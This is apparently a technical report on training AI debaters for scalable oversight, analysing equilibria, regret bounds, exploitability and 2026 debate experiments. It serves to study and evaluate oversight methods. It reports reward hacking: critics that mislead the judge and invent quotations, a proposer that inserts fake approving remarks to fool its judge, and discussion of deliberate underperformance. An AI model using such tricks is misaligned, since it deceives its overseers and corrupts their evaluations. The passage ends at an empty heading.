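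For practical training, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best response. They also suggest that a developer can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded. This works only if the estimator is close to a best response, because a dishonest prover could earn just as much against a weak estimator. The most important thing to measure is therefore how far the estimator is from a best response. There is reason to expect this distance to be a problem, since Guan and Hou (2026) found in *When Debate Fails* that the game's equilibrium incentives did not reliably produce equilibria that gradient training could learn.

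A reviewer should check which version of the paper a safety case cites. The earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The paper's last three authors found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 revision by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Does a dominant strategy make training easier to trust?

In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026, the proposer breaks its claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to $\rho$. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses. Otherwise the critic draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities given by the same calculation, and the process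 repeats on that subclaim. After $d$ levels, the judge rules on the subclaim that remains.

Suppose the proposer claims that most of 99 papers support a finding and lists 66 that do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so a critic that checks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the proposer lists only 50, one wrong paper would overturn the conclusion. The sensitivity is then 50, and the critic can reject the argument without checking any of them.

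Under the protocol's first theorem, an honest proposer always wins if it can find a breakdown that stays within the sensitivity limit at every level and can answer all the resulting subclaims. Under the second, a proposer that gives a wrong answer loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, whatever it does in the debate. This holds for each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions.

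With $\rho=4$ and three levels, the critic has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer in each run. About 293 independent runs raise that chance to 99%. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every path would take 970,299 questions to the judge. Another theorem shows that little improvement on $\rho^d$ is possible when the players can only query the judge as a black box. If every step is as sensitive as the limit allows, any method that is right 90% of the time needs at least $0.8\rho^d$ queries, which is about 51 in this example.

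*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both players. This holds for the proposer because no policy can do better than always winning. For the critic, the claim needs a qualification. If a proposer always hid its error in the first subclaim, a critic that always picked that subclaim would be more likely to win a single run than one that followed the sampling rule. The sampling rule instead guarantees a minimum chance of success whatever the proposer's habits. Against a wrong answer, it is close to the best policy only when it is repeated many times.

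The paper also states that training for dominant strategies is "much more stable and tractable" than training for leader-follower equilibria, but it gives no experiment or citation for this. The claim is plausible because the critic's rule is a calculation, so a developer can program the critic instead of training it. The proposer then learns against a fixed opponent, which removes the cycles in which each player forgets how to counter the other's earlier strategies.

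However, training against a fixed opponent may still not find the best policy, because gradient descent can get stuck and a model can deliberately underperform. The incentive may also be weak. In the example above, a proposer that lies about everything might still win 63 debates out of 64. A dominant strategy is what a perfect learner would play, and its existence is no evidence of how close a real learner has come to playing it.

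The theorem is more helpful if the developer runs the protocol as a check on finished answers. Its guarantee then applies to any proposer, however it was trained, and a low rate of losses in these checks limits the rate of wrong answers. The developer would no longer need to prove that training reached an equilibrium. It would still need a judge that rules correctly on the final subclaims and a valid rule for combining them, and it would have to pay for the repeated runs. The October protocol therefore greatly reduces what a developer must prove about training if the developer keeps checking answers this way. It helps much less if the developer drops the debate after training and relies on what the proposer has learned. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* had already described an honest strategy that always succeeds, but its protocol requires the proposer to write out the entire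 argument.

### Regret bounds as a certificate

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that their play approaches equilibrium. The proof works by limiting regret, which is the extra reward a player would have earned by using the best single policy from the start, against the opponents it actually faced. Suppose that the players use policies $A_1,\dots,A_T$ and $B_1,\dots,B_T$ over $T$ rounds of training, and that each player's average regret is at most $r$. Then

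$$\max_{A'} \frac1T\sum_{t} V(A',B_t) - \frac1T\sum_{t} V(A_t,B_t) \le r$$

$$\frac1T\sum_{t} V(A_t,B_t) - \min_{B'} \frac1T\sum_{t} V(A_t,B') \le r$$

Now let $\bar A$ be the policy that picks one of $A_1,\dots,A_T$ at random before each debate, and define $\bar B$ in the same way. Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards that the players actually earned and leaves

$$\max_{A'} V(A',\bar B) - \min_{B'} V(\bar A,B') \le 2r$$

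The left-hand side is the exploitability of the averaged pair, so neither player can gain more than $2r$ by switching, and the pair is a $2r$-equilibrium. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) traces this connection to 1999 work by Freund and Schapire, and *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) includes a short proof.

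The certificate covers the averaged policies, but developers normally deploy the last checkpoint (the final saved version of the model), which can be very different. Suppose a proposer hides a bug in one of two modules and a critic has time to check only one. The proposer scores 1 if the bug escapes and −1 if the critic finds it. At first the bug is in module 1 and the critic checks module 2. The critic switches to module 1 and finds the bug, so the proposer moves it to module 2. The critic follows, and the cycle repeats. After each full cycle, both players have zero regret, and their averaged policies, which choose each module half the time, are exactly at equilibrium. But the last proposer in each cycle hides the bug in the module the critic is checking, so it could gain 2 by moving the bug.

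A developer could deploy the average by saving every checkpoint and picking one at random for each question. This would require running many large models, including poor ones from early in training. Averaging the models' weights would not work as a substitute, because the resulting model might not behave like a random choice among the originals.

Other guarantees concern individual checkpoints. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes convergence of the average, of the best checkpoint and of the last. If only the best checkpoint is close to equilibrium, the developer still has to identify it. Even when the last checkpoint's exploitability shrinks to zero, training may drift among several equilibria without settling on one. This is another reason the claim about the game has to cover every equilibrium.

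Guarantees for the last checkpoint require special algorithms and can be weaker than those for the average. One such algorithm is extragradient descent, in which each player tries out a step before making its real update. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) reports that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the last policies and $1/T$ for the averages. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 would take 10,000 steps for the last policies and 100 for the averages. These results are for games much simpler than language model training, such as those with a known table of payoffs.

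Nobody has proved a useful regret bound for language models trained by debate. One obstacle is the number of possible statements, as with the result for tabular games. Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, put the number of strategies at perhaps $2^{1000}$ and said that none of the algorithms in his textbook on the subject could handle such a game.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, tried to get around this by assuming access to an oracle, an idealised tool that finds the best response to everything the opponent has played so far. Even with an exact oracle, an efficient algorithm for a game with $N$ possible actions may still have regret of order $\sqrt N$, which is $2^{500}$ here. If the oracle adds suitable random noise to the rewards before choosing, the total regret falls to order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. An average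 regret of 0.01 would then take about seven million rounds, ignoring constants.

The oracle is the weak point of this approach for a safety case. In debate training, finding a best response would mean training a language model. The developer would then have to show that this training had found the best policy, which is the kind of claim the certificate was supposed to establish. Hazan described the algorithm as "not yet practical", though he thought the ideas behind it could improve debate.

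Gradient descent has regret bounds, but they require the loss to be a convex function of the values it adjusts, which roughly means that the loss has a single valley. Neural network losses are not convex in the network's weights. For non-convex losses, researchers use a weaker measure called local regret, which could at best support a claim about a local equilibrium.

A developer also cannot calculate regret from the rewards logged during training. Regret depends on both the reward each player received and the reward the best policy would have received, and that policy may never have appeared in training. Finding a better policy gives only a lower limit on regret, but the certificate needs an upper limit.

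## Reading the training record

Training debaters produces reward curves, saved checkpoints and many transcripts. Buhl and colleagues would accept diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs as evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium. Three experiments from 2026 show that even this modest conclusion can be hard to draw.

### What a flat reward curve can mean

A reward curve may level off because the players have reached an equilibrium. It may also level off because they are stuck at a poor local solution, like the critic that never asks which version of a library is running. Other possible causes are that the players learned nothing from training, or that a model is deliberately performing below its ability. The curve can look the same in all four cases.

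Models can fail to learn even if the rules of the game are sound, because useful feedback can be rare. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that prover-estimator debate needs a number of debates proportional to $\rho^d$ before the rewards carry a noticeable signal, where $\rho$ is the stability number and $d$ is the number of levels. With $\rho=4$ and three levels, that is about 64 debates, ignoring constants. In simple recursive debate, where the critic picks one of $q$ subclaims at random, the number grows as $q^d$. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, the critic would catch a single hidden flaw about once in 1,000 debates.

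Self-play win rates are also hard to interpret because, in a zero-sum game, they show which player is ahead and not how good either one is. If the proposer wins 60% of debates both halfway through training and at the end, both players may still have improved a great deal in between. The developer can check by having saved checkpoints debate each other. If the final proposer wins 75% of debates against the halfway critic, and the halfway proposer wins only 45% against the final critic, both players kept improving after the halfway point. If the proposer wins 60% in all four pairings of halfway and final players, neither player has gained an advantage over its earlier opponent.

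This kind of test, called cross-play, can refute a claim of equilibrium. If an earlier proposer earns 0.1 more against the final critic than the final proposer does, the final proposer's gap is at least 0.1. Cross-play can't confirm the claim, because it covers only policies saved during training.

A reviewer also needs to know how much each model changed during training, to distinguish players that have settled from players that never learned. The usual measure is KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to the same text. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

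The height of a plateau can be more informative than its flatness, because the test of success that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest depends on the prover's average reward. But the developer would have to measure that average very precisely. In the earlier example with $\rho=4$ and three levels, an honest prover earns only about 0.004 on average. If the reward had a standard deviation of 0.5 across debates, the developer would need about 250,000 debates to reduce the standard error to 0.001.

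### A prover that hardly changed

Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY reading-comprehension dataset. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. Once the players had broken that claim down into one that was simple enough, a stronger commercial model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) checked the simpler claim several times, and the majority verdict was treated as the truth.

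Both players started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. In every iteration, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). In every fifth iteration, they also trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training ran for at most 100 iterations, so the prover received at most about 20 updates.

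Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed close to 0.6, and its Brier score remained noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model was almost flat. Guan and Hou say a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They also tried Llama models with three and eight billion parameters, but the estimator's Brier score still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days.

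One transcript from the three-billion-parameter run suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities close to 0.5 at every level, although it was given the passage. An estimator that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the truth is, so the score gives the prover no signal about which of its subclaims are good.

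Guan and Hou conclude that there is an "incentive–optimization mismatch" between the theory and gradient-based training, and they call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". Their experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. To show such a mismatch, they would need a run in which the rewards reliably favored honest play and the policies changed substantially, but the players still ended up dishonest. They report that the rewards correlated only weakly with correctness and that the prover barely changed.

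Their limitations section offers more ordinary explanations. The models were small and the computing budget was tight. To save tokens, they kept the debates shallow and the breakdowns small, which excluded most of the situations where obfuscated arguments arise. They built no test of obfuscation, and training did not directly reward coherent breakdowns. They write that these limitations "likely contributed to the lack of clear learning", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scale and implementation were not responsible.

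The training game also differed from the one in the theorem. Guan and Hou do not mention the prover claiming that probabilities are too high or too low, although its rewards in the original protocol depend on those claims. Their estimator learned from the commercial model's labels instead of trying to minimise the prover's reward. The two players were therefore not in a zero-sum game, so even a converged run would not have tested the theorem directly. Guan and Hou did update the estimator several times for each prover update, in line with the theorem, but training still did not work.

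A simple control would have helped to locate the problem. Guan and Hou could have trained the same prover, with the same settings, on a reward known to be easy to learn, such as a point for each subclaim that quotes the passage. If the KL divergence had still been flat, the problem would have been in the training set-up. If the prover had learned to quote, the debate rewards would have been the more likely cause.

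Guan and Hou propose a sensible order for further work. They would start with final claims that a program can check, and train the estimator alone until its probabilities are well calibrated. They would then train the prover and estimator together, and test for obfuscation only once joint training is stable. Their plan implies that better engineering might fix the failure, and they say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. A safety case that includes a flat reward curve should also include the KL curve.

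### Better answers and a worse judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on competition mathematics at about the same time. Wells and colleagues used copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, as the debaters and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic attacked it. In a longer version of the game, the proposer then replied, and the critic had the last word.

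Wells and colleagues compared the two debate games with two ways of training a proposer alone. In one, the reward came from the known correct answers, which should give an upper limit on performance. In the other, the weak judge scored the solution without hearing from a critic. Accuracy on held-out questions rose in all four cases, and both debate games finished between the two forms of solo training, as the researchers had expected. These results come from a single random seed, so it is unknown how much they would vary between runs.

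The judge got worse while the proposer improved. In the longer game, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for example by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. Sometimes the critic agreed that a solution looked correct, then denounced it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. When Wells and colleagues used the Qwen model as the judge instead, the same trend appeared more slowly.

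It may seem odd that a proposer can learn mathematics from a judge that rejects good solutions. Let $a$ be the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution, $b$ the chance that it accepts an incorrect one, and $p$ the share of questions that the proposer answers correctly. If $a$ and $b$ stay fixed, the proposer's average reward is

$$pa+(1-p)b = b+p(a-b)$$

The reward rises with accuracy as long as $a$ is greater than $b$, even if both are small. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions ($a = 0.1$) and 2% of incorrect ones ($b = 0.02$). A proposer that improves from 60% to 80% accuracy then raises its average reward from 0.068 to 0.084, which is a weak incentive. If the critic wins every debate, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, and the incentive disappears.

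A lying critic is therefore compatible with an honest equilibrium, which requires only that the proposer's answers be correct. But it makes the proposer's incentive to answer correctly much more fragile, because a slightly more persuasive critic could remove what is left of that incentive. A lying critic is also a problem if the developer keeps using debate after deployment. Buhl and colleagues would check the agent's final research paper through repeated debates and use the paper only if it passed all of them. This critic would make the check reject most good papers.

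Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the questions, and they suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from learning to work within the limit. The experiment is still useful to a reviewer because it separates the accuracy of the proposer from the reliability of the judge, which someone writing a safety case might conflate.

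### A plateau that lasted

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. A single model, about as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it.

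The critic saw the proposer's solution and wrote one short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither the players nor the judge had access to the true answers during training. Kenton and colleagues used those answers only to monitor progress and to train a separate model for comparison.

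| Training method | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. Its advantage over the judge alone is only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. The results are also less certain because the four debate runs differed in their word limits and prompts, and the 45% figure depends on a single run with true answers.

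The results after the peak matter more for a safety case. When the proposer trained with the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Under debate, its accuracy levelled off and stayed there. The developer would need labelled answers to stop a run at peak accuracy, and debate is meant for tasks that lack them.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth. Let $a$ and $b$ again be the shares of correct and incorrect answers that the judge accepts, $p$ the share of answers that are correct, and $r=pa+(1-p)b$ the share that the judge accepts overall. The coefficient is then

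$$(a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r(1-r)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The coefficient is useful because a judge can give mostly correct verdicts while barely distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 74 of those and 24 of the 25 incorrect ones. It is right 75% of the time, but its coefficient is only about 0.08.

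Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The proposer learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or the critic, approving its own work. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. In one example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders remain possible after lunch. The proposer assumed the last letter always arrived after lunch. It then added invented remarks praising its logic and gave the wrong answer, 128, which the judge accepted.

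The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during this training. A developer could notice such a change without knowing any correct answers, but it is only a warning sign. When Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker judge, its evaluations became shorter under every training method, including those where accuracy held up better.

With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer did not develop the same tricks. Some critiques were useful. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and chose a boundary value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic pointed out the mistake within its 100-word limit, and the judge correctly ruled against the proposer.

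### Had training reached an equilibrium?

The reward curve was flat, but both players could still have been changing at the same rate, so Kenton and colleagues played checkpoints against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and later. The proposer improved against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, and the critic improved for roughly the first 25%. After the 40% mark, neither player improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling. Accuracy levelled off at about the same time as the proposer.

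This is much better evidence than a flat curve alone, and it is consistent with a local equilibrium. But comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints could miss slow changes that add up over a long training run. They also provide no evidence about strategies that neither player had tried.

The use of one model for both roles weakens the inference further. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, and let $V(\theta_A,\theta_B)$ be the proposer's average reward when the proposer uses weights $\theta_A$ and the critic uses $\theta_B$. Leaving aside penalties and the details of the algorithm, each training step moves the shared weights in the direction

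$$\nabla_{\theta_A}V(\theta,\theta)-\nabla_{\theta_B}V(\theta,\theta)$$

Here the gradient $\nabla_{\theta_A}$ gives the weight change that would help the proposer most, and $-\nabla_{\theta_B}$ gives the one that would help the critic most. Training stops when the two changes cancel out. A local equilibrium requires each gradient to be zero, so a shared model can stall at a point where either player would still improve if it had its own weights. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning. A developer could check for such a stall by training each role for a while on its own copy of the final model.

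A further experiment suggests that the critic had mathematical ability it was not using. Its reward had levelled off early, so Kenton and colleagues trained critics on solutions from a frozen proposer, using the true answers to set the reward. A critic that only had to say whether a solution was correct learned to do this reasonably well, but one that had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict made slow progress. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy, for the critic to learn to use that ability. The rewards in these tests are not comparable with those in the main experiment, so they do not measure how far the critic was from a best response.

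A separate problem is that the debate-trained proposer, even at its peak, answered about 25% of the held-out questions wrong. Many of these questions may have been too hard for the model, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stopped short of the level reached with true answers. Whatever the reason, this error rate is far above the small share that an honest equilibrium allows. Either the run reached an equilibrium that was not honest in the sense a safety case needs, or it plateaued without reaching one.

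### The critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a limit on the critic's output, critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost all prompts. The judge was biased towards long answers. The blog post that accompanies *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds that accuracy collapsed in these runs. This fits the calculation above, because a proposer that loses whether or not it is right gets no extra reward for being right.

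Kenton and colleagues stabilised the game by penalising critiques that exceeded 50, 100 or 150 words and by reducing the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value. They believe that debate training probably results in players hacking the judge unless the developer restricts them. Even with the word limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. With the 150-word limit, the critic occasionally dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

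The limit changes what a developer can claim, because any equilibrium of this game is among critics that keep to about 150 words. If a flaw takes 400 words to explain, a critic that found it might have no way to increase its reward by reporting it. A theorem about debate without such a limit may not apply, and the developer would have to show that important flaws in its own domain can be explained within the limit. That claim might be reasonable for competition mathematics, but much less so for a research paper based on two weeks of work.

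Kenton and colleagues had also told most of their critics to act as honest brokers and confirm correct solutions. Early in training, these critics often did so. By the end they rarely conceded anything, and critics told to argue against the solution learned the same behaviour. A safety case should therefore not cite an instruction to be honest as evidence about a trained debater if the reward favours something else.

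The Google DeepMind team keeps only the proposer's first answer after training, so it is willing to accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer learns to be correct. It still considers the critic's behaviour a serious limitation, because the restrictions that contain this behaviour may also suppress good criticism.

### Weaker judges, extra rounds and bad instructions

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to rely more on the debate. Training with the judge alone went wrong fastest. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critic helped more. With the reply, training with the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. The reply made no difference when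 the judge was at full strength.

This is some evidence that more debate can make up for a weaker judge, which is the main hope behind the method. The transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. The proposer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. Still, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had the reply.

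The weakened judge with the extra turn lost accuracy at about the same rate as the normal judge did in ordinary debate, but from a lower starting point. So even in the successful runs, the judge slowly got worse. Buhl and colleagues plan to continue training throughout deployment, which could expose a judge to far more training than these experiments did. A developer would have to measure the decline over a comparable amount of training.

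Kenton and colleagues also instructed the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it complied, although it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. After training, its solutions were indistinguishable from those of a proposer with normal instructions, and it reached a similar peak accuracy. The same happened when they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, though the judge then performed worse.

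The result shows that the reward can outweigh an instruction in the prompt, but it is weak evidence about a model that has its own goal and acts to protect it. The instructed proposer sometimes gave correct answers and received more reward for them. A model that was exploration hacking would avoid giving those answers in training, so the reward could not reinforce them. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned misalignment to future work.

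If a model's rewards are nearly as high on new questions as on training questions, this may only mean that it has learned a trick that fools the judge on both. Developers often treat such a small difference as a sign that the model has learned something general, but Kenton and colleagues found a smaller difference when a judge set the rewards than when true answers did. Their explanation is that a trick that fools the judge works on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

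The evidence is also mixed on whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* that improving the proposer against a static critic worked about as well as improving both.

### What the three experiments support

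The judge held up better in the Google DeepMind experiment than in the one by Wells and colleagues. The word limits, the harder questions and the longer hidden reasoning could each have contributed. Nobody has varied them one at a time, so a developer can't yet say which conditions make debate training stable.

| Experiment | What it supports in a safety case | What it does not support |
| --- | --- | --- |
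| Guan and Hou | Rewards can stay flat because the players have not learned. Small models may be unable to produce coherent subclaims or calibrated probabilities. | Any conclusion about where successful training would lead, or about how well prover-estimator debate resists obfuscated arguments. |
| Wells and colleagues | Proposer accuracy can rise while a critic misleads the judge. | A claim that the judge is reliable, that the result would repeat with other seeds, or that accuracy would keep rising once the critic wins every debate. |
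| Kenton and colleagues | With a restricted critic, accuracy on competition mathematics can level off without collapsing. The cross-play results fit a local equilibrium. | A global equilibrium, a low error rate, success with unrestricted critics or on tasks without checkable answers, or the absence of deliberate holding back. |

### Records a developer should keep

The most useful training records are those that could show the equilibrium claim is false. Reward curves are not enough for this, and some of the other evidence cannot be reconstructed after training.

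Before training starts, the developer should test the judge and the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking whether the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims rather than simply accepting them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when both conditions held. The developer should also record the judge's known weaknesses. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of the published ways to fool a judge are learned by models trained against it, so that developers can screen judges in advance.

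During training, the developer should keep:

- Checkpoints of both players at regular intervals, with the results of cross-play between distant checkpoints as well as neighbouring ones. Distant pairs can reveal slow drift or long cycles.
- The KL divergence from the starting model for each role, and the size of each role's gradient if the two roles share weights. These records help to distinguish players that have settled from players that never learned or are pulling against each other.
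- The judge's error rates on questions with known answers, with wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers counted separately. The judge in the Wells experiment mainly made the second kind of error, and an overall accuracy figure could have hidden the cause.
- Verdicts on a sample of debates from people, or from a stronger judge that plays no part in training. The Google DeepMind team suggests using a stronger model in this way for tasks without true answers. Its verdicts would only be a proxy for the truth, and the developer should say so.
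- Randomly chosen transcripts from every stage of training, with the lengths of the critiques and of the judge's explanations. Hand-picked transcripts are of little use, because a trained critic can produce both excellent criticism and nonsense.
- The part of each reward that comes from the verdict and the part that comes from penalties. Otherwise, a critic that learns to stay within its word limit can look like one that has learned to argue better.

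The developer should also keep records of failed runs. Kenton and colleagues found their word limits by trial and error, and the collapse of the early runs is some of the most important evidence in their paper. A reviewer needs to know how many versions of the game the developer tried, what changed between them and whether labelled answers guided the choice among them. If labelled answers did guide it, the developer has to explain how it would have recognised a bad version on questions without labels.

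## Measuring how far trained debaters can be beaten

Cross-play between checkpoints tests each player only against opponents that training happened to produce. To estimate how much a better opponent could gain, a developer has to search for one, usually by training new players for that purpose.

### Gaps and exploitability

With $V(A,B)$ again standing for the proposer's average reward, the gaps of the proposer and the critic, meaning the most each could gain by switching policies alone, are

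$$g_A=\max_{A'}V(A',B)-V(A,B), \qquad g_B=V(A,B)-\min_{B'}V(A,B')$$

Neither gap can be negative, because a player can always keep its current policy. Exploitability is their sum:

$$g_A+g_B=\max_{A'}V(A',B)-\min_{B'}V(A,B')$$

*ApproxED* (2023), which proposes ways of computing equilibria from learned best responses, uses exploitability as its main measure of closeness to equilibrium.

An invented game shows how the calculation works. The proposer either answers honestly or gives a false answer. The critic either checks the answer carefully or attacks it in vague, confident language. The table gives the proposer's chance of winning.

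| | Careful check | Vague attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dishonest answer | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Suppose training has produced a proposer that is honest 90% of the time and a critic that checks 50% of the time. Against this critic, an honest answer wins 0.7 of debates and a dishonest one 0.35. The proposer's average is therefore

$$0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.35=0.665$$

The proposer would do best by always being honest, which would win 0.7 of debates, so its gap is $0.7-0.665=0.035$. The proposer would win 0.74 of debates if the critic always checked and 0.59 if the critic always attacked vaguely, so the critic's gap is $0.665-0.59=0.075$. Exploitability is therefore $0.035+0.075=0.11$.

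In this game's only equilibrium, the proposer is always honest and the critic always attacks vaguely. This is an honest equilibrium with a useless critic, much like the critic Wells and colleagues ended up with.

The figure of 0.11 depends on conventions that differ between papers. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) calls the sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability, which would be 0.055 here. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) divides by twice the range of the payoffs, which would give about 0.09. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1 would double the original figure to 0.22. A developer who compares a measurement with the limit in a theorem has to use the same convention for both. It is also best to report the two gaps separately, because the theorem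 on prover-estimator debate limits what each player could gain.

Timbers and colleagues also divide the total between the players another way, by measuring how far each policy's worst result falls short of what perfect play would guarantee. Perfect play gives the proposer 0.6 in the example, so the trained proposer falls short by 0.01 and the trained critic by 0.1. The sum is still 0.11, but this division shows that the critic could gain 0.075 mostly because it was playing badly, and only slightly because the proposer was weak. In a real debate game nobody knows what perfect play would earn, so a developer usually can't make this distinction.

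### Zero exploitability with a misled judge

Now suppose that confident falsehoods sway the judge, so a dishonest answer beats a vague attack 90% of the time instead of 50%. A proposer that is always honest could now gain by lying to a critic that always attacks vaguely. But if the proposer lies too often, the critic does better by checking. The two pressures balance when the critic does equally well either way. If $h$ is the share of honest answers, this happens when

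$$0.8h+0.2(1-h)=0.6h+0.9(1-h)$$

The solution is $h=7/9$, so the proposer is dishonest about 22% of the time. The critic checks one time in three, and honest and dishonest answers each win two thirds of their debates. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so exploitability is zero.

The pair from the original example, which answers dishonestly 10% of the time, has an exploitability of 0.07 in this new game. If training moved that pair to equilibrium, exploitability would fall to zero but the share of dishonest answers would more than double, so low exploitability is evidence of equilibrium but not of honesty.

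A small change in the judge can cause this. Let $x$ be the chance that a dishonest answer beats a vague attack. When $x$ is below 0.6, the proposer is always honest at equilibrium. Once $x$ passes 0.6, the share of dishonest answers is $0.2/x$, so it jumps from zero to about a third. It then falls as the judge gets worse, because the critic checks more often. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a formal study of learning through debate, similarly warns that accuracy may suffer disproportionately if the verifier is not fully reliable.

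### The method's origin in poker and board games

Calculating exploitability exactly means covering every situation that can arise in the game. Timbers and colleagues describe this as barely feasible for one form of two-player poker, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and impossible for Go, which has about $10^{170}$. Poker researchers had instead used local best response, a shallow search guided by a hand-written rule.

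Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written rule with learning. Once one player's policy is frozen, its opponent faces a single-player problem, so one can use standard reinforcement learning to look for a good solution. Their challenger combined learning with search. The search could use the frozen player's policy but not that player's hidden cards, because a real opponent would not see them either.

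In two small games where the exact answer could be calculated, the method found between 86% and nearly 100% of the true figure. In a larger game, a simplified form of poker, the learned challenger found 99% of the possible gain against a player that acted at random, while local best response found 65%. Against a player that always called, the learned challenger found only 69% and local best response found 99%. A developer who relies on one kind of search can therefore judge even a very weak player to be much harder to beat than it is.

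A strong opponent can also be a poor test. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to choose at random. Against a player that always chooses rock, it only breaks even on average, even though always choosing paper would win every game. For the same reason, a developer who wants to measure a proposer's weaknesses has to train a critic against that particular proposer, rather than rely on the best critic available.

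The chess results show how the method can fail. The challenger learned to beat a chess program saved after 50,000 training batches, but not one saved after 100,000 or more. The chess program was still fairly weak. With search, it could beat level 5 of the chess engine Stockfish but no higher level. Timbers and colleagues believe the challenger never won by chance against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

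Researchers still use the approach. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exact exploitability for small poker games and, for larger games, trains a newly initialised challenger against the fixed policy for 10,000 updates. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. It trains a separate challenger for each seat at the table, against checkpoints from different stages of Solly's training. Later checkpoints were harder to exploit, which is a useful sign of progress even if the exact gaps are unknown.

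### Running the test on debaters

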